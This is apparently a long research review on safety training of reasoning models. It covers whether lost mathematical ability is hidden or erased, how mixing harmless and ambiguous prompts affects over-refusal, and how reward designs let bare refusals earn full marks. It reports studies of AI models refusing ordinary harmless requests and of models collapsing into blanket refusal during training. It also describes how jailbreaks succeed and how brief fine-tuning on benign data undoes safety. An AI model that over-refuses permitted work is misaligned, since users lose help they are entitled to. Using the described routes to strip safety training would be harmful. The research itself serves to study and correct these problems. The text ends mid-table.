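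The researchers think early training pushes the model's internal activity for every person in the same direction, towards the answers on B's list. This stops the model from giving A's answers but preserves the differences between individuals that it needs to recall those answers. When they subtracted the shared change from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared. A slow decline remained, which is a real loss caused by separate changes to individual facts.

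The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on facts it already knew. Fine-tuning it on new facts lowered its recall of the old ones. Removing the largest direction of change from each weight matrix restored its recall of most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect, which shows that shrinking the update a little isn't enough.

The old facts returned on their own only when the new facts were arbitrary. When the new facts followed a pattern that helped the model guess the answers, the shared shift remained useful and the old facts stayed hidden. DirectRefusal pairs every prompt with nearly the same response, so a shared shift towards refusal would always be useful. If the mechanism also applies to reasoning, further training on DirectRefusal would not bring the reasoning back.

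Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) also separate a fast loss from a slow one in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They pretrained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules but could still interpret them in context. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

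The two kinds of loss also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. The common optimiser Adam moves each weight by roughly $\eta$ per step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel and it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to move a given distance $d$ is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

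Across three learning rates, the suppression of the deleted rules followed the first formula, and the loss of the internal representations followed the second. Raising the learning rate tenfold would therefore bring suppression ten times sooner but real loss a hundred times sooner. Zhang and colleagues found that safety training spared R1-7B's reasoning at $5\times10^{-6}$ but not at $5\times10^{-5}$, a rate ten times higher. The formulas make real loss a more serious possibility at the higher rate, but they don't establish that it occurred.

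Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French. It recovered French immediately if they reintroduced it early, but relearned it much more slowly once its internal representations had begun to degrade. Speed of recovery is therefore a reasonable test of whether an ability is hidden or lost. In two larger models trained to write code, this separation between losing a behavior and losing the representations behind it appeared only in limited cases.

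Internal change is a less reliable sign that an ability is lost than slow recovery is. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) counts forgetting as real if the model's average internal activity on an old task has moved more than a fixed distance. A shared shift like the one in Palit and colleagues' experiment could move that average a long way without erasing anything.

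### Restoring an ability with a different prompt

If an ability is only hidden, the right prompt may bring it back without any change to the weights. Kotha and colleagues (2024) proposed that fine-tuning biases a model towards its newly learned abilities and leaves the older ones in place. Palit and colleagues cite the 2024 work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost abilities.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) give an example of such a bias in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained models on a series of language tasks and then tested them on the earlier ones. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, one model answered "Health and Wellness", a topic label from the last task it had learned. The model seems to have misjudged which task it had been given, rather than forgotten how sentences relate.

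Researchers tried to restore the models' earlier abilities by giving them the start of a correct explanation. Llama-2-13B needed the first 40% of the explanation before it reliably matched its earlier performance, and the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B needed 80%. But the researchers found that anything beyond the first 20% could give away information about the answer. With only the first 20%, the 7B and 13B models recovered part of their performance, which is better evidence that the ability was hidden rather than lost.

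In a second experiment, the researchers searched for a meaningless string of text to add to each question. For at least 90% of the sampled questions that a model had got right before this training and wrong afterward, some string restored the correct answer. I find this less convincing than it sounds, because they ran the search separately for each question and aimed it at the correct answer or the start of a correct explanation. Many of the tasks had only two or three possible answers, so a strong enough search might push a model to any of them. A useful control would be to search for strings that produce wrong answers, or right answers to questions the model could never answer.

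### Ten examples that switch on refusal

Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on only ten examples from each of three safety datasets. Before this training, the model gave safe responses 38.3% of the time and refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts. The table compares the results, in percent, with those from training on about 1,000 examples.

| Dataset | Safe responses, 10 examples | Safe responses, about 1,000 | Harmless prompts refused, 10 examples | Harmless prompts refused, about 1,000 |
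|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 89.3 | 99.5 | 48.2 | 50.2 |
| STAR-1 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 69.8 | 50.8 |
| R1-ACT | 88.4 | 98.4 | 56.2 | 18.8 |

They conclude that safety training may mainly activate knowledge the model already has. This seems right for recognising harmful requests. Ten examples can't teach a model about every kind of harm in three tests, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the same family, already gave safe responses 82.8% of the time.

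Independent evidence for this comes from models that had not been retrained. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal signal associated with refusal as reasoning models worked through harmful requests. For most of the reasoning trace, the signal was about as strong as in well-aligned chat models, but it dropped sharply just before the answer. Disabling the parts of the network that suppressed the signal reduced the attack success rate to below 10% in poorly aligned models. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports that inserting a short safety reminder during the trace usually restores safe behaviour within a few reasoning steps.

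Another check is to make a model start its response with "I'm sorry", which contains no information about what is harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) did this with two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had lost much of their safety after fine-tuning on ordinary data. The attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version originally aligned with 256 examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version aligned with 10,000. If the models were merely continuing an apology, the effects on the two versions should have been more similar. The larger effect on the second version suggests that it could still use what it had learned in its earlier safety training.

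But the ten-example models refused about half or more of the harmless prompts. They had learned to refuse anything that looked suspicious, which is a cruder skill than judging whether a request is harmful. This fits the earlier experiment in which Llama-3-8B learned an irrelevant reply to harmful requests about as easily as a refusal. So the ten examples may have activated the models' ability to recognize harm while teaching them a new habit of refusing.

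The result also concerns safety rather than reasoning, which is the subject of the fourth premise. Xie and colleagues don't report reasoning scores for the ten-example models. Those scores would be valuable, because if ten examples can restore most refusals without making the models worse at mathematics, much of the safety tax is unnecessary.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that complex safety data may suppress reasoning in the same way that reasoning training masks safety. In its tests, SafeChain training lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by about 20%, even when the training data also included reasoning examples. But the drop alone doesn't show whether the ability was lost or only hidden.

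### Tests that could tell the difference

Four tests would distinguish between the explanations for a low mathematics score. The table shows the expected result of each test if one explanation accounts for most of the drop.

| Test | Model refuses | Model skips thinking | Model breaks format | Model can't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only attempted answers | Score recovers | Score stays low | Score recovers | Score stays low |
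| Force a trace to begin | Score often recovers | Score recovers | Score stays low | Score stays low |
| Sample many answers | Some are correct | Some are correct | Many are correct when read by hand | Almost none are correct |
| Retrain briefly | Fast recovery | Fast recovery | Fast recovery | Slow recovery |

*Scoring only attempted answers* means leaving out refusals and unreadable answers. A fair comparison uses the original model's score on the same problems, because the trained model may have refused the hardest ones. Suppose a model used to solve 60 of 100 problems and now refuses 30, gives unreadable answers to 10, and solves 36 of the other 60. Its score on attempted problems is 60%, the same as its old score on the full set. But if it refused the hardest problems, the original model would probably have scored above 60% on those it attempted, so some ability may have been lost.

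*Forcing a trace to begin* means writing its first few words for the model and letting it continue. If a model has only stopped opening traces, this should restore its score. But forcing can fail without showing that the ability is lost. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compared a model trained repeatedly on the same worked solutions with one trained on them only once. After both had further training on bare answers, unrelated to safety, the first model's median response was 103 tokens long, against 1,294 for the second. Forcing the first model to begin a trace didn't settle whether it could still reason, because it often stopped after a few lines or got stuck in loops.

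Nudging that model removed only 6.5% of its extra loss after training on bare answers, and 41% after training on ordinary instructions. But twenty updates of training on how to reason removed at least 97% in both cases. The researchers had decided in advance to consider the reasoning suppressed, not lost, if five updates removed three-quarters of the extra loss, and they concluded that it was suppressed. A prompt's failure to restore an ability is therefore weak evidence that the ability is gone.

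*Sampling many answers* shows whether a model can still solve a problem occasionally. If its chance of success on each attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with a 5% chance per attempt would have about a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. The method works best when lucky guesses are unlikely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right answer only about 6% of the time. On a four-option GPQA question, 16 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer.

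Brief retraining is the most informative test, but it requires giving the same retraining to a control model that never had the ability, to measure how much a model can learn from the retraining alone.

Researchers have often counted refusals by safety-trained reasoning models, but mostly on ambiguous prompts and not on mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues, who named the safety tax, report only overall accuracy in their experiment. Zhang and colleagues sampled several answers to each AIME problem, but reported the average score and not how many problems the model solved at least once. None of the studies of safety training covered so far prevents a model from ending its reasoning trace early, or retrains a damaged model on reasoning and compares it with a control. Most of the evidence on whether the ability is hidden therefore comes from models that lost facts, refusals or reasoning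 in other kinds of training.

### Could retraining teach the ability again?

A model that recovers after retraining may have lost the ability and then relearned it. This is unlikely in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people, because the retraining examples contained none of the test answers. It is much more plausible for mathematics, where practice on one set of problems teaches methods that work on others.

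Recovery after retraining is especially weak evidence of a hidden ability in s1.1-7B, because its developers used only about 1,000 worked examples to turn a chat model into a reasoning model. If the safety-trained version recovered after another 1,000, it might have learned to reason a second time. To show that the ability was only hidden, the model would have to recover with far fewer examples, or much faster than a chat model given the same ones.

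Psychologists have known since Ebbinghaus's work in 1885 that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, and Palit and colleagues note that neural networks show the same effect. Researchers could test for it after safety training by giving both the damaged model and the original chat model ten, thirty and a hundred worked solutions. If the damaged model improved much faster, some of its reasoning training must have survived. If the two improved at the same pace, that would be the first strong support for the fourth premise.

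Two other kinds of experiment avoid the problem by not teaching the lost material. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes image classifiers that lost up to forty points of accuracy on an old task. The researchers left the networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on their internal activity. For two of the three kinds of network, the linear classifier came within about one point of the original accuracy, while a control using random features did poorly. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that knowledge deliberately removed from a small network could return after training on unrelated material. The weights consistently moved back along the path they had taken during removal, which random drift would not explain.

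In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repaired fine-tuned models without any training data. They calculated how fine-tuning had changed each weight matrix, separated the change into components, and removed the smaller ones as noise. Across two models, one of them a reasoning model, this reversed about 81% of the damage on average while keeping 97% of the performance on the newly learned task. The result shows that much of the damage can be separated from the new skill. It doesn't show whether the ability was lost or only hidden, because removing part of the change restores part of the original model, and the threshold removes at least half of the components in each matrix.

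Limited capacity could also cause real loss. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a small model that has learned almost as much as it can hold may have to overwrite old information to store anything new. This is unlikely to explain any loss from DirectRefusal, because a thousand copies of nearly the same refusal contain very little to store. Accumulated random changes to the weights, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments, are a more plausible cause.

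I think much of the ability that seems lost after a short run of safety training is probably only hidden, though I infer this from other kinds of training. The case is weaker for long runs and high learning rates.

### Why a hidden loss still matters

A person who asks a chatbot for help with algebra can't retrain it and often can't force it to begin a reasoning trace. For anyone who fine-tunes the fragile model in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* and stops there, "the reasoning is gone in practice". The same would be true for a company that downloads a safety-trained model and runs it unchanged.

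Developers can repair the model, but doing so may make it less safe. Reasoning training reduced s1.1-32B's safety in the first place, so even a brief return to it could undo some of the safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that 100 examples of ordinary instruction data were enough to undo much of a model's safety training, though ten safety examples then reversed the damage. A developer who restores a model's mathematical ability with more reasoning training would have to measure its safety again.

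## Mixing in harmless, ambiguous and reasoning prompts

The most direct remedy is to mix the harmful prompts with harmless prompts, ambiguous prompts, or mathematics and coding problems in the same training run. These additions serve different purposes, so evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the others do.

The mixing ratio λ is the share of harmful prompts in the training set. With a safety reward $r_s$ on harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward $r_n$ on harmless ones, RL maximises

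$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[r_s]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[r_n]$$

Suppose a refusal earns a reward of 1 on a harmful prompt and 0.1 on a harmless one, and a helpful answer to a harmless prompt earns 0.9. When 90% of the prompts are harmful (λ = 0.9), a model that always refuses averages 0.91, while a model that refuses only the harmful prompts and answers the rest helpfully averages 0.99. When 10% are harmful (λ = 0.1), the averages are 0.19 and 0.91. A model that always refuses therefore loses more reward as the share of harmless prompts grows.

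GRPO doesn't use this average, because it compares only responses to the same prompt. Among eight responses to a harmless question, the helpful ones get positive advantages and the refusals get negative ones, and λ determines how often training pushes the model toward helpful responses in this way. If all eight responses are refusals, there is no helpful response to reinforce. Harmless prompts are therefore probably better at preventing refusal collapse than at reversing it.

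If the plain harmless prompts are all about things like souvenirs from local markets, a model can separate them from harmful prompts by vocabulary alone, and it may still refuse to explain how to shoot a goal in football. Ambiguous prompts prevent this because they use alarming words in requests that the model should answer.

Mathematics and coding problems give the model direct practice at reasoning. This is a form of rehearsal, continuing to train on old material while learning something new, which prevented most of the forgetting in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with fictional people. Chat prompts are weaker practice for mathematics, since a model can often give good advice about souvenirs, for example, without much reasoning.

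### The five mixtures in TARS

Kim and colleagues trained TARS models on 2,000 prompts each, setting the harmful share, λ, to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. They split the harmless prompts evenly between ordinary requests and ambiguous ones, so at λ = 0.7 a model trained on 1,400 harmful prompts, 300 ordinary ones and 300 ambiguous ones. Because the total stayed at 2,000, raising λ also raised the number of harmful prompts, from 200 to 1,800. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of having more harmful prompts.

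As λ rose, the models resisted more jailbreaks, but they answered fewer of XSTest's safe prompts and wrote shorter reasoning traces. Kim and colleagues print one response from each of three models to a request for an Instagram post that recommends binge eating and vomiting. None of the models wrote the post. Their reasoning traces were roughly 450 words long at λ = 0.1, 240 at 0.5 and 180 at 0.9. These are single samples, but the average length during training also fell as λ rose.

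The model trained at λ = 0.5 also adjusted the length of its reasoning to the type of request. On Sorry-Bench, a set of harmful requests sorted by topic, its traces averaged 290 tokens for hate speech and 457 for advice that calls for a qualified professional. A model that gave the same refusal every time would have produced traces of similar length for both.

Kim and colleagues repeated the sweep with supervised fine-tuning and found that varying the ratio from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference. Zhang and colleagues saw over-refusal rise sharply when they left out their 100 harmless examples, but they were comparing ratios of about 0.91 and 1. The two results are consistent if the first few harmless examples provide most of the benefit. Including those examples also raised the attack success rate from 1.3%–2.0% to 4.0%–7.3%. The benefit may be overstated because the 100 examples and the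 150 prompts used to test over-refusal both came from XSTest.

Kim and colleagues tested whether ambiguous prompts matter by training TARS models without them. Models trained with ambiguous prompts refused less at ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and were about as safe. The ambiguous training prompts came from OR-Bench and the test prompts from XSTest, so what the models learned carried over to a differently built set.

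Kim and colleagues also tested the λ = 0.5 models on GPQA, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, sampling 10 to 20 answers to each question. The TARS model scored somewhat higher than the original Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GPQA and MATH-500, and slightly lower on MMLU-Pro. It also did better than the models trained by supervised fine-tuning. All the scores were low compared with those of models trained for mathematics.

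They report these benchmarks only at λ = 0.5, so the sweep shows how safety, refusals and trace length change with the ratio, but not how mathematical performance does. Without a score for the harmful-only model, we also can't tell whether the harmless prompts protected anything. Perhaps this small chat model would have kept its modest mathematical ability at any ratio.

### One harmless prompt for every harmful one

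*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because the researchers added harmless prompts without changing the harmful ones. They used two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model responded 64 times to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, and three safety classifiers voted on every response. The researchers kept the prompts that succeeded on some attempts but not all, which left 2,388 for the 8B model. They then fine-tuned each model on its own safe responses to either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half.

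In the mixed version, an ambiguous prompt followed each harmful one. The ambiguous prompts were harmless but written like jailbreaks, with long role play or hypothetical framing. The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak and the refusal rates for ambiguous and plain harmless prompts, all in percent.

| Model and training | Successful attacks | Ambiguous prompts refused | Plain prompts refused |
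|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| 8B, hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| 8B, random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| 8B, random half, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| 3B, original | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| 3B, hardest half, mixed | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| 3B, random half | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| 3B, random half, mixed | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

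Adding one ambiguous but harmless prompt for each harmful one cut the 8B model's refusals of plain harmless prompts from 32–36% to 14–17%, while attack success rose by 3 to 5 points. Learning to answer the harder, ambiguous prompts evidently helped with the plain ones too. But the model still refused about three times as many plain prompts as it had originally, so this ratio was not enough to undo the damage.

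The choice of harmful prompts also mattered. All four mixed runs used λ = 0.5, but the 8B model refused 49% of ambiguous prompts after training on the hardest jailbreaks and 30% after training on random ones. A mixing ratio taken from one dataset may therefore work differently on another.

On WildGuardMix, another set of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time against the original 8B model and 4.4% against the one trained on the mixed random half, so the harmless prompts cancelled the whole safety gain on that test. Gupta and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they write that the mixed models remain well below the original on all three safety tests.

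### Do chat prompts protect mathematics?

Gupta and colleagues tested only safety and refusals. The best source for reasoning scores after training at the same ratio is *MAGIC*, by Wen, He and colleagues (2026). They trained three chat models with GRPO on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts, while a second model learned to rewrite the prompts to provoke mistakes. The reward penalised both refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones.

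The table gives each score before and after training, in percent. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's chat replies to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Model | GPQA | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 → 30.8 | 73.3 → 73.5 | 33.7 → 33.2 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.1 → 33.7 | 79.6 → 79.5 | 38.1 → 31.0 | 93.6 → 88.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 23.4 → 23.9 | 68.4 → 67.0 | 24.2 → 24.1 | 90.8 → 93.2 |

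Wen and colleagues conclude that training largely preserved general abilities. Their MMLU results support this, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and both Qwen models got worse at GPQA, which requires more reasoning. Even on GPQA's full 448 questions, a single score has a standard error of about two points, so either drop could be noise. Llama scored no better than guessing both before and after training. Still, the two Qwen drops together weakly suggest that chat prompts protect compliance better than reasoning. The 14B model's chat quality also fell by seven points, although half of its training prompts were harmless chat.

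These models don't write long traces, so two of the large losses described earlier are clearer warnings for reasoning models. DeepSeek-32B got much worse at mathematics after imitating empty traces, and so did s1.1-7B after Xie and colleagues trained it on R1-ACT, although both training sets included harmless prompts. But R1-7B kept its mathematical ability without any harmless prompts when the refusals came with written-out reasoning. So harmless chat prompts are not always enough to protect mathematical ability, and sometimes they aren't needed.

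None of the studies covered so far replaces chat prompts with mathematics problems at a fixed λ and then tests mathematics. The best comparison of chat data with reasoning data is still the one by Jiang and colleagues, which used the same mostly harmless prompts with different responses. Training preserved R1-7B's coding ability when the responses contained reasoning, but not when they were GPT-3.5's ordinary chat responses. The kind of response a model is trained to give to a harmless prompt seems to matter more than the harmlessness of the prompt.

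Models that handle images as well as text show a similar pattern. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training LLaVA-1.5-7B on a mixture of safety and helpfulness data still made it perform worse. Safety data with written-out reasoning preserved more of its general performance, even without helpfulness data.

*FalseReject* (2025) trains models on a mix of 90% general data and 10% safety data. The general data is drawn from 114,000 reasoning examples by DeepSeek-R1 for reasoning models, and from a broad collection of 940,000 examples for other models. These two kinds of added data can't be compared directly, because any difference in results could come from the type of model. Training also starts from base models that haven't yet learned to follow instructions, so they need the general data to gain abilities as well as to keep them.

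### What developers have mixed in

Mixing old data into RL is older than reasoning models. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 towards human preferences to make InstructGPT, and found that it got worse at reading comprehension and at translating French into English. They added a second term to the training objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

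This term makes ordinary pretraining text more probable while RL raises the reward, and γ sets its weight. It reduced the losses without removing all of them, and it worked better than a larger KL penalty, as one would expect, because the KL penalty covers only responses to the training prompts, while pretraining text covers a far wider range of subjects.

DeepSeek rehearsed reasoning more directly by keeping mathematics problems in R1's last RL stage. A more recent mixture from OpenAI gives safety-related data a much smaller share. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture with conversations that reward traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. Compared with a model trained for the same amount on the standard mixture alone, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests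 of alignment and health advice that the researchers had not built the data around. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. When the researchers limited the 5% to conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects.

A small share of well-chosen data, half the lowest λ in the TARS sweep, can therefore change behaviour broadly. But this was an experiment, and no released model is known to use the recipe. The 53 tests also don't measure mathematics. The 5% differed from harmful-only data in kind as well as in amount, because Jagadeesh and colleagues designed the conversations so that a blanket refusal would be a poor response.

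Lambert reports that some 2026 models learn from several specialist models. A single mixing ratio no longer describes their training, and the balance between safety and mathematics depends on how they learn from each specialist.

### How much rehearsal is enough

Even when reasoning problems are in the mixture, there may be too few of them. Sun and colleagues train on safety, reasoning and ordinary harmless prompts together, and they derive a condition for when the safety part does damage. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. One training step changes the weights by $-\eta(g_s+\beta g_r)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is the weight given to reasoning. If the step is small, the reasoning score changes by about

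$$\eta\langle g_s,g_r\rangle+\eta\beta\lVert g_r\rVert^2$$

The first term is the effect of safety training on reasoning, which is negative when the two gradients conflict. The second is the gain from rehearsal. If $\lVert g_r\rVert=1$ and $\langle g_s,g_r\rangle=-0.3$, the reasoning score rises by $0.2\eta$ when $\beta=0.5$ but falls by $0.1\eta$ when $\beta=0.2$.

Sun and colleagues count the whole loss of $0.3\eta$ as a safety tax in both cases, because they compare the step with one that trains on reasoning alone. A developer who only wants to keep the model's existing ability can accept the first case. The amount of rehearsal needed to keep that ability depends on how strongly the gradients conflict, which varies with the model and the data and can change during training, so no single ratio will suit every run.

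Rehearsal also takes effect with a delay. If the model already solves nearly all the practice problems, $g_r$ is small, and the second term, which contains its square, is even smaller. Rehearsal therefore does little to counter the loss of ability until some has already been lost. Sun and colleagues discard problems that the model almost always solves, because these give almost no training signal. This saves computation, but it also removes problems that would begin to give a signal if safety training damaged the model's ability to solve them.

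Sun and colleagues' models lost very little ability on average, but their method also removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient, so the result can't be credited to rehearsal alone. Rehearsing an ability during safety training also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps it. The 7B model got worse at competitive programming even though the reasoning data included coding problems.

### Will any harmless data do?

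Harmless data is easy to obtain, but training on it alone slightly weakened safety and did not reduce over-refusal in Gupta and colleagues' control runs. They trained the 8B model on its own responses to plain harmless prompts, using as many prompts as in the jailbreak runs. Successful attacks on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, rose from 1.1% to 6.8%, and refusals of ambiguous prompts rose from 22.4% to 32.4%. Plain harmless data might have worked better alongside harmful prompts, but Gupta and colleagues mixed only ambiguous prompts with the harmful ones.

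Some harmless examples weaken safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) selected examples that are harmless in content but push a model away from its safety behaviour and towards ordinary helpful answering. It trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 examples containing different shares of them. Small shares had small or unstable effects, while a set made up entirely of them did the most lasting damage to safety. Adding ordinary harmless data only partly reversed the damage, even when the data came from a different source. A developer who adds harmless data to reduce refusals could therefore undo some of the safety training without including any harmful answers.

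Reasoning data carries the same risk. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies how training on harmless reasoning examples can weaken a chat model's safety. Its main dataset contains 10,000 examples and no harmful content. A keyword search flagged only 146, nearly all because they mentioned the poison ricin in a chemistry or science problem. The effect can be large. Reasoning training undid much of the caution of Huang and colleagues' 32B chat model. It may therefore be most important to include harmful prompts when training on the data that best helps preserve mathematical ability.

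The effects of the safety data vary just as much. *DataRx* (2026) reports on three chat models trained on school mathematics problems mixed with different amounts of safety data. More safety data generally made the models safer but also more prone to refuse harmless prompts, though the effect depended on the dataset. A few examples from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced successful attacks, but adding more sometimes increased them again. *DataRx* suggests that the models may have overfitted to the few kinds of risk in the Aegis examples.

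### Choosing a ratio

A developer can fairly safely infer that some harmless prompts are much better than none, that some of them should be ambiguous, and that a higher λ will usually mean more refusals. How much over-refusal to accept depends on who uses the model. For the 8B model that Gupta and colleagues trained on a random half of the jailbreaks, mixing raised attack success by 4.8 points and lowered refusals of plain harmless prompts by 19 points. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were jailbreaks and the rest were plain harmless prompts, the mixed model would give about five more harmful answers and about 1,900 fewer needless refusals. A developer of a homework assistant would probably accept that trade, but a developer whose model could help someone make a weapon might not.

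Choosing the ratio of harmless to harmful prompts by one combined score is risky. Fu and colleagues trained two small reasoning models with 8 to 128 harmful prompts and one, two, five or ten harmless prompts for each harmful one. Their method, OPSA, beat training on self-generated examples in 46 of the 48 combinations, and they conclude that OPSA is insensitive to the composition of the data. But their score averages three tests of harmful answers and two of over-refusal, so it can hide more over-refusal behind fewer harmful answers.

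In a related experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 96 harmful prompts mixed with between 96 and 960 harmless ones. With their strongest safety instruction, the combined score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across these mixtures. But the refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts varied much more, averaging 19.0% with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. For the combined score to stay that steady, the other error rates, mostly for harmful answers, must have moved in the opposite direction. The mixtures probably produced quite different models that happened to get similar combined scores.

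A developer can't infer from these results which ratio protects mathematical ability. Kim and colleagues tested reasoning at only one ratio, and Fu and colleagues' grid covers only safety and refusals. Even a published ratio would be hard to copy, because λ is measured in prompts rather than tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, 1,000 refusals of 15 tokens each contain 15,000 tokens, while 100 harmless answers of 500 tokens each contain 50,000. That mixture is 91% harmful by prompt count but 23% harmful by token count.

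A useful experiment would keep the harmful prompts fixed, add either chat or mathematics text in equal amounts, and test AIME and over-refusal at several ratios of added text to harmful prompts. It would also need a harmful-only baseline and enough attempts at each AIME problem to detect a loss of a few points. Until someone does this, a developer who needs a model to stay good at mathematics must test it at every ratio they consider.

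## Rewards that a bare refusal cannot satisfy

Mixing other prompts into training changes what a model practises, but a bare refusal can still earn full marks on harmful prompts. Developers can address this directly by changing the reward to score helpfulness as well as safety, or to score the reasoning trace. Some proposed rewards, however, still give a bare refusal full marks on these prompts.

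### The TARS reward

The reward that Kim and colleagues designed for TARS combines a safety score, a helpfulness score and a format check:

$$r=\begin{cases} r_f\, r_s & \text{for a harmful prompt}\\ r_f\, r_n & \text{for a harmless or ambiguous prompt}\end{cases}$$

The format score $r_f$ is 1 if the markers around the trace are present and in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The safety score $r_s$ is the one from the wallet example. A moderation service computes it from the final answer alone. The helpfulness score $r_n$ comes from GRM, an open model trained to predict which answers people prefer. GRM's raw score $g$ can be any number, so the formula $1/(1+e^{-g})$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of 2.2 becomes 0.9, and −2.2 becomes 0.1.

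The table shows the rewards for a harmful request and an ambiguous one, with made-up GRM scores.

| Response | How to steal wallets | How to shoot a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Empty trace, bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 |
| Long trace, reasoned refusal | 1 | 0.1 |
| Empty trace, helpful answer | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Long trace, helpful answer | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Any response without the closing marker | 0 | 0 |

A bare refusal still earns the full reward on the harmful request, so only the harmless and ambiguous prompts discourage blanket refusal. Even on those prompts, an empty reasoning trace passes the format check, so reasoning increases the reward only when it improves the answer. It might do so for a difficult question, but probably not for an easy one about football.

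Kim and colleagues also tried GRM as the reward for harmful prompts. They plotted each trained model by how well it resisted jailbreaks and how many of XSTest's safe prompts it answered, then drew curves through the best trade-offs. The curves for GRM and for separate rewards lay close together, but the separate rewards covered a wider range, so a developer using them can choose a safer model and accept more refusals. They also claim that separate rewards give a better trade-off, but the curves are too close together to support that.

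One of the GRM versions appears to have been trained without harmless prompts, because Kim and colleagues present it as an alternative to mixing. If so, it is the closest thing to a direct test of the first premise. The earlier model, trained on harmful prompts with a pure safety reward, refused harmless questions, but this version, trained with a preference model as the reward, reached roughly the same trade-off as the models trained on mixtures. That would mean a better reward can prevent blanket refusal without any change to the prompts.

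### Answering briefly instead of refusing

Penalizing refusals differs from rewarding helpfulness, and in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) the difference appears in the length of ordinary answers.

Jev is a commercial model that answers a fixed yes-or-no question about a response with a probability. Lee and colleagues used it to train two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO. The training set was 40% harmful prompts, 30% ambiguous prompts and 30% general instructions. For harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability that the response was harmful. For all other prompts, it was 1 minus the probability that the response was a refusal.

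Under this reward, a refusal to an ordinary question scores close to 0, but a one-line answer scores about as well as a thorough one. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a second version that changed the reward on harmless prompts to

$$\frac{h}{4}-p_{\text{refusal}}$$

where $h$ is Jev's helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. A plain refusal now gets about −1, a barely useful answer 0.25 and an excellent one 1. The reward on harmful prompts didn't change, so a bare refusal there still earned nearly full marks.

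They trained each model twice with each reward, using different random seeds, and the table gives both results. AlpacaEval is a set of 805 ordinary instructions, HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard is a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Model and reward | AlpacaEval answer length (tokens) | Preferred to the original model (%) | HarmBench requests that succeeded (%) | OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused (%) |
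|---|---|---|---|---|
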